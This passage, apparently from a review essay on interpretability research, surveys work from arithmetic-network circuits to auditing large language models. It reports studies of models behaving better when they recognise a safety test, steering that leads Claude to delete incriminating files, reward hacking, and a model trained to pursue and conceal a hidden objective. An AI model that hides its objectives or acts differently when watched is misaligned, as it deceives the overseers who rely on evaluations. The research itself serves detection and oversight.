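Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by changing the network. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%, because the values no longer cancelled. Replacing each unit's non-linear step with an absolute value lowered the loss. Their account predicts this because one unit can then do the work of two, but they saw no reason to expect it if the network was multiplying matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fit the coset account equally well.

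In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier teams had correctly described single units but not how the units work together. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) Each unit draws on one irreducible representation, as Chughtai's team had observed, and is nearly constant on cosets, as Stander's team had observed. Wu and colleagues added that the representation's matrices permute a small set of points. For permutations of four items, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five items, the usual set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a complete circuit has one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

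This explained a puzzling result from the first study, in which networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest set of points has 5 members for the representation learned more often and 10 for the other, so a circuit needs at least 25 units for the former and 100 for the latter.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work by cosets alone, and the interventions had the same kind of effect. The interventions could have refuted the coset account if they had failed, but their success supported it less than it had seemed to.

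More recently, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, in an idealised form of training from random starting weights, every unit settles on a single irreducible representation with probability 1. For modular addition and similar tasks, each unit almost always settles on the frequency that was strongest in it at the start, and different units settle on different frequencies. This is a small example of the theory of training that Simon and colleagues expect. The proof starts from the training rule rather than from a finished network, so it independently supports part of what the interpretability researchers found. However, it assumes units that square their totals instead of replacing negative totals with zero. It also assumes training on every possible pair, so it does not explain how a network handles pairs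 it has never seen.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues found the gaps in their own understanding by trying to prove that the networks were accurate. Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced this test in 2024, using small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. A researcher who understands the mechanism should be able to write a shorter proof, because many inputs will be alike in the ways that matter. The test therefore scores an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the proven minimum accuracy is to the actual accuracy.

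For permutations of five items, checking every input means running the network on 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues' program instead builds an idealized version of the network that follows their explanation exactly. This version treats all pairs symmetrically, so a single run shows how far the right answer's score is above the others for every pair. The program then calculates from the weights how much the real network's scores could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealized version and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, that pair doesn't count towards the guarantee. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it wrong, because the calculation doesn't depend on the explanation being true.

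The researchers tested their program on 100 networks. It took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair of inputs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers found that many of these failed cases departed from the explanation, for example by lacking units for certain pairs of points. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

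A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it covers every input and depends on how closely the weights match the explanation. A poor guarantee is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation may be sound while the method of turning it into a proof is too cautious. The coset account scored zero even though it captured something true about nearly every unit. The approach may also be hard to extend to larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small irregularities in the weights, each harmless on its own, added up to a large uncertainty when a proof had to allow for the worst case.

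### Networks with a known answer

The researchers in these disputes had advantages that nobody has with a language model. Stander and colleagues could test every input and check each hidden unit against all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five items. They still found the work difficult, and they had no known correct explanation to compare with theirs.

Researchers can know a network's mechanism in advance if they start with the algorithm, as engineers did with the 6502 microprocessor. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, converts short programs into the weights of a transformer. These programs do tasks such as sorting a list or counting how often a token has appeared. Because the compiler assigns every variable a location in the network, researchers can compare an interpretability method's results with the actual mechanism. In a 2023 study, Arthur Conmy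 and colleagues used ACDC, their automatic method for finding circuits, to recover the circuits of two compiled programs.

That test is necessary but easy, because Tracr gives each variable its own directions and sets most weights to zero, while training tends to spread information out. A method could pass it and still fail on a trained network. InterpBench, a benchmark from Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), is meant to be more realistic. They start from a known algorithm but train the network by ordinary small corrections, with extra terms in the loss. One term lowers the loss when swapping a chosen part's state has the effect expected from the algorithm. Another raises it when swapping any other part's state changes the answer. The resulting network has learned weights and a circuit in a known place.

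On these networks, ACDC and a refined version of a faster, gradient-based method recovered the planted circuits better than several alternatives. Such rankings help researchers choose a method, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will be right about a language model, whose circuits may be larger, overlap more, or have backups. Researchers also know only that the planted circuit works, and other explanations may pass the same tests, as the enumeration of XOR networks showed.

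### Training networks to be readable

The networks in InterpBench are trained to follow algorithms that researchers already know, so they can't reveal new ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI didn't specify an algorithm. They trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the most restricted models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each hidden unit could then affect only a few others, which made it harder to spread one piece of information over many units.

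"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares ordinary language models with sparse ones, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task at or above a set level. The remaining parts were the circuit. In models with the same overall loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ordinary models' circuits.

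One task was to close quoted text in Python with the right mark, which can be single or double. An early hidden unit turns on for any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value there, which the model uses to predict the matching mark. A person can follow every step, and the roles of the two units are clear from both what activates them and what they affect.

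Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in a commercial language model.

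Training a network to be readable narrows the gap in difficulty between training it and understanding it, partly by making the analysis easier and partly by making the training harder. The researchers still had to choose tasks, search for circuits and work out what the remaining units did, and they chose tasks simple enough for a short explanation to exist.

Sparse training would also be of limited use if people had to give up their most capable models to benefit from it. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. In early experiments, they could shift the ordinary model's behaviour in the expected direction by changing a readable unit in the sparse model and converting that change into the ordinary model's activations.

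## Reading large language models

Commercial language models are too large for the checks that helped settle disputes about the arithmetic networks. Nobody can run these models on every possible text, and their makers did not train them to be readable. Researchers have instead tried to work out what a few internal states are for, one behaviour at a time. Many of the most thorough attempts concern Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same networks.

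### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they replaced the model's feed-forward steps with these features, kept its own attention patterns, and added corrections where the replacement's output differed from the original. This let them calculate how much each feature directly raised or lowered each later one. They drew the results as an attribution graph, with features as points and effects as arrows. They then removed the weakest points and arrows and manually grouped features with related meanings.

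For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But the graph describes the stand-in, which might work differently from Claude, so the researchers also tested the path in Claude itself. When they replaced its Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, its answer changed to Sacramento.

They also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, although a model that writes one token at a time could leave the choice of rhyme until the end of the line. Suppressing these features there and adding one for "green" changed the last word, while the same change at any other token had no effect. Suppressing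 "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to wording that leads to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

One of those poems had a first line ending in "light". Adding the "green" feature made the model end the second line with "verdant green", so the feature controlled the last word even though the result didn't rhyme. The better evidence that the model normally works this way is that the "rabbit" feature was active without intervention, and that suppressing it changed the line.

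Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always choose a word in advance. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published examples that had worked.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for calling a state a plan. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word and to write something beforehand that suits that word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models always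 wrote "a". When writing couplets, the models often represented a rhyming word early, but even the large ones seldom wrote the rest of the line to suit it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time (margin of error 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). The swap had almost no effect in every other model, because the model still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly reports that steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while steering at the line break worked only in some.

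A probe finds the rhyme in the state at the line break in both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, but Gemma uses that state to choose its rhyme and Llama apparently does not. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses it in the poems where the researchers found and changed the features.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find internal states linked to this recognition and measure their effect. The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier snapshot and looked for SAE features that had become more active on the tests, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content. They added other features related to fiction, dreams and simulations, and made four directions by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another.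 In one pair, one sentence described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real.

They then steered the model away from each direction while it responded to 100 invented situations in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Responses that mentioned a test | Responses with unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | over 80% | 0% |
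| Steered away from a test-related direction | fewer, for every direction | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Steered along one of ten random SAE features | slightly fewer | 0% |

The random features served as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave. None of the ten random features had that effect, so the directions related to tests had something more specific in common. Even when the model acted unethically in 9% of the situations, it did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11%.

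Anthropic considers several other explanations. A direction might combine recognising a test with a tendency to behave ethically, although the sentences used to make the four directions don't mention good or bad conduct. Steering might also have made the model reason less carefully. In one example, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this model. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" might also respond to real requests that look fraudulent, in which case suppressing it would make the model less wary of such requests as well as less likely to recognise a test.

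Steering raised the rate of unethical actions from zero to a few per cent on a test about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity separated ethical from unethical ones only slightly better than chance.

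There is therefore good evidence that these directions affect whether the model mentions a test, but weaker evidence that they explain its good behaviour. Anthropic points out that the effect need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

Later work supports the narrower claim. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering also made open models mention tests more often, though the size of the effect varied between models. But steering is not always the most effective method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker more often when its prompt describes an evaluation. Adding a sentence saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering was less effective. Anthropic has since reported that the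 internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts before looking for the states. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The result was one direction for each emotion.

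These directions were active on suitable passages in other texts, including ones that did not name an emotion. To check that the directions were not just tracking particular words, the researchers changed only the dose in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Activity along the directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers mainly tested their effect on the model's preferences. They had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities with high ratings tended to activate the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71), and those with low ratings tended to activate "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then steered with one direction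 at a time while the model read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a direction had tracked preferences before steering, the more steering with it tended to change the ratings (a correlation of 0.85).

That is strong evidence that the directions affect choices, but weaker evidence that each stands for a separate emotion. The correlation could be just as high if every direction contained some amount of a single pleasant–unpleasant direction and only this shared part affected the choices. Better evidence for separate meanings comes from the words that each direction makes more likely. "Desperate" and "sad" are both unpleasant, but the "desperate" direction makes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, while the "sad" direction does so for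 "grief" and "tears".

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that these directions influence blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing it properly). They call this pattern "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything. The directions follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than one character's mood. Activity along "afraid" may therefore reflect a frightened user or a character in a story, and it would often be a mistake to conclude from it that Claude is afraid.

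### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a copy of the model they wanted to study, inserted recorded activations followed by a question in ordinary language, and trained the copy to answer. The training questions had known answers. Some asked about the instructions the original model had received, some about properties of a text such as its sentiment, and some about which words came before or after.

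Such an oracle is hard to score on other questions because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare with its answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models trained on information the researchers already knew. Other researchers had trained 20 of these models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and recorded activations while these models processed a sentence containing only a person's name. When asked for a fact about the person, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time.

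Using only a name avoids a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text. Its answers would then seem to reveal the model's internal processing but would show only what the model had read. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to avoid this by splitting a model's written reasoning in two. They recorded activations from the first part and asked about the second, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part.

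Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. Bauer and colleagues found that checking for agreement among ten answers to the same question helped. On the secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers had to agree, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that condition.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a passage of text z. Another copy turns the text back into an activation, R(z). Training tries to reduce the average of

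‖h − R(z)‖²

so that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. In the finished systems, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This formula scores a description and shows how to improve it, but it doesn't measure truth, so a description good enough to rebuild an activation can still contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage did not mention. False statements about the input were common, and their rate stayed about the same during training even as the reconstruction improved. True statements tended to matter more to the reconstruction and to recur at neighbouring tokens, but neither pattern was reliable enough to verify an individual statement.

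Those checks work only for statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. To test statements about the model's processing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions and converted the change back into activations. In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit concerned only the reward, this is good evidence that the description had identified something the model used.

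Some descriptions mentioned a test. These were rare for real coding sessions, appearing for 2 of 50 transcripts. On 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, they appeared for more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to make these descriptions less common. The descriptions therefore tracked what they should have, but the percentages do not measure how confident the model was that it was in a test.

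In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made the descriptions easier to check. Their system turns an activation back into source text, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. A researcher can compare the recovered text with the original and see where an error began. However, this shows only what can be decoded from the activation, not whether the model uses it.

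### Auditing a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective so that others could try to find the objective. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

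Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a combination of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Lindsey and colleagues later found that features related to the biases were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. They suggest that training had tied the objective to the assistant character as a whole.

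AI agents have since repeated the audit. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their describing system and a new SAE on general text without the documents. Their agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, talked to the model, chose which internal states to examine, and wrote a report. Some agents given the descriptions found the objective without seeing any training data, while the SAE did not reliably help. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

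The description might not have come from the state it was supposed to describe. The describing system began as a copy of the model being studied, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Given a state about an odd use of chocolate, it might have supplied the link to reward models itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training drew out the model's latent knowledge, which is consistent with this. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may not care where the link came from, but someone asking what that internal state is for would need to know. Researchers could test this by starting the describing system from an ordinary copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether it still mentions reward models.

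### Whether AI agents narrow the gap

AI agents can now do much of the routine work of interpretability, such as labelling features, choosing prompts, examining states and proposing explanations. They can produce explanations faster than people can, which helps because searching for explanations is a large part of why analysis is harder than training. In the audit, though, the researchers knew the right answer, and they had another Claude model grade the reports after comparing its judgements with their own on 22 of them. With an ordinary model, the right answer isn't known, so someone or something still has to find out which of the agents' explanations are true.

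An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. From these descriptions, the researchers guessed that the training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They searched the data and found such examples.

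The agents also don't always need interpretability. When they could search only the first stage of the training data in the audit, they often found the documents about the Oxford study almost immediately, and access to the descriptions gave them no advantage. So part of the benefit comes from searching the training data, which agents can do for any model whose data they can read.

### What researchers should aim for

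In 2025, Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Lindsey and colleagues, who include Olah, argue for working from the bottom up, with as few assumptions as possible about what a model contains, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. A simple probe may be enough to test a proposed mechanism, but proposing it is often the hardest part. Their work on rhymes supports this view. They had expected the model to improvise the end of the line, and after they reported that it planned ahead, Ma and Rui could test for planning in other models with simpler methods.

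Lindsey and colleagues, who support this approach, describe the remaining gaps as "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is safe, and they expect other methods to replace their transcoders. Anthropic calls interpretability one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with an objective score. His team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, uses the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example, and Nanda argues that simple steering worked better there than complicated methods. The results in the system card are more mixed, because the two directions that produced the widest range of bad behaviour in automated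 audits were a simple difference between two sentences and a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more fundamental criticism in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody should expect an explanation of such a system in terms of its smallest parts to be short enough for a person to follow. They would rather start with patterns across many neurons that correspond to things people care about, such as honesty. The emotion directions show what this approach can achieve. But the researchers who found them had to list the emotions in advance, and researchers may not think to list a hidden objective.

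Researchers still pursue both approaches. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. Anthropic's work in 2026 draws on both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses, test those hypotheses by other methods, and plan to include the descriptions in pre-release checks of future models.

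### Inputs that nobody tested

The pragmatic approach relies on tests, and a method that passes them may fail on the unusual inputs where it matters most. Lie detectors with excellent scores have failed when giving the true answer meant disobeying. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising a test changed its conduct in some scenarios but not in others, such as the financial-crimes test. A developer who had relied on that test alone would have concluded that recognition made no difference to the model's conduct.

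Readings of internal states can sometimes predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task and found that they followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Each transformer's attention patterns on familiar inputs helped to predict which rule it would follow, even when ablation showed that the rule did not depend on those patterns. This favours the pragmatic approach, because the patterns were useful without being part of the mechanism. But a correlation across hundreds of small networks may not hold for a single large one, especially one trained differently.

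A complete account of a model's mechanism would cover every input, but nobody has one for a large model. Attribution graphs do not provide one, because each graph uses the attention patterns and corrections for a single prompt. A researcher who wants to study another prompt has to make another graph. For now, even researchers who want full reverse engineering have to judge from a sample of inputs.

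This limits what developers can conclude when they look for a problem and find nothing. If a reading suggests a problem, they can check it, as Anthropic did when it found the mistranslated training data. If the reading suggests no problem, the model may be safe or the method may have missed something. Lindsey and colleagues think that a clean result from their method should make people only slightly less worried that a model is dangerous.
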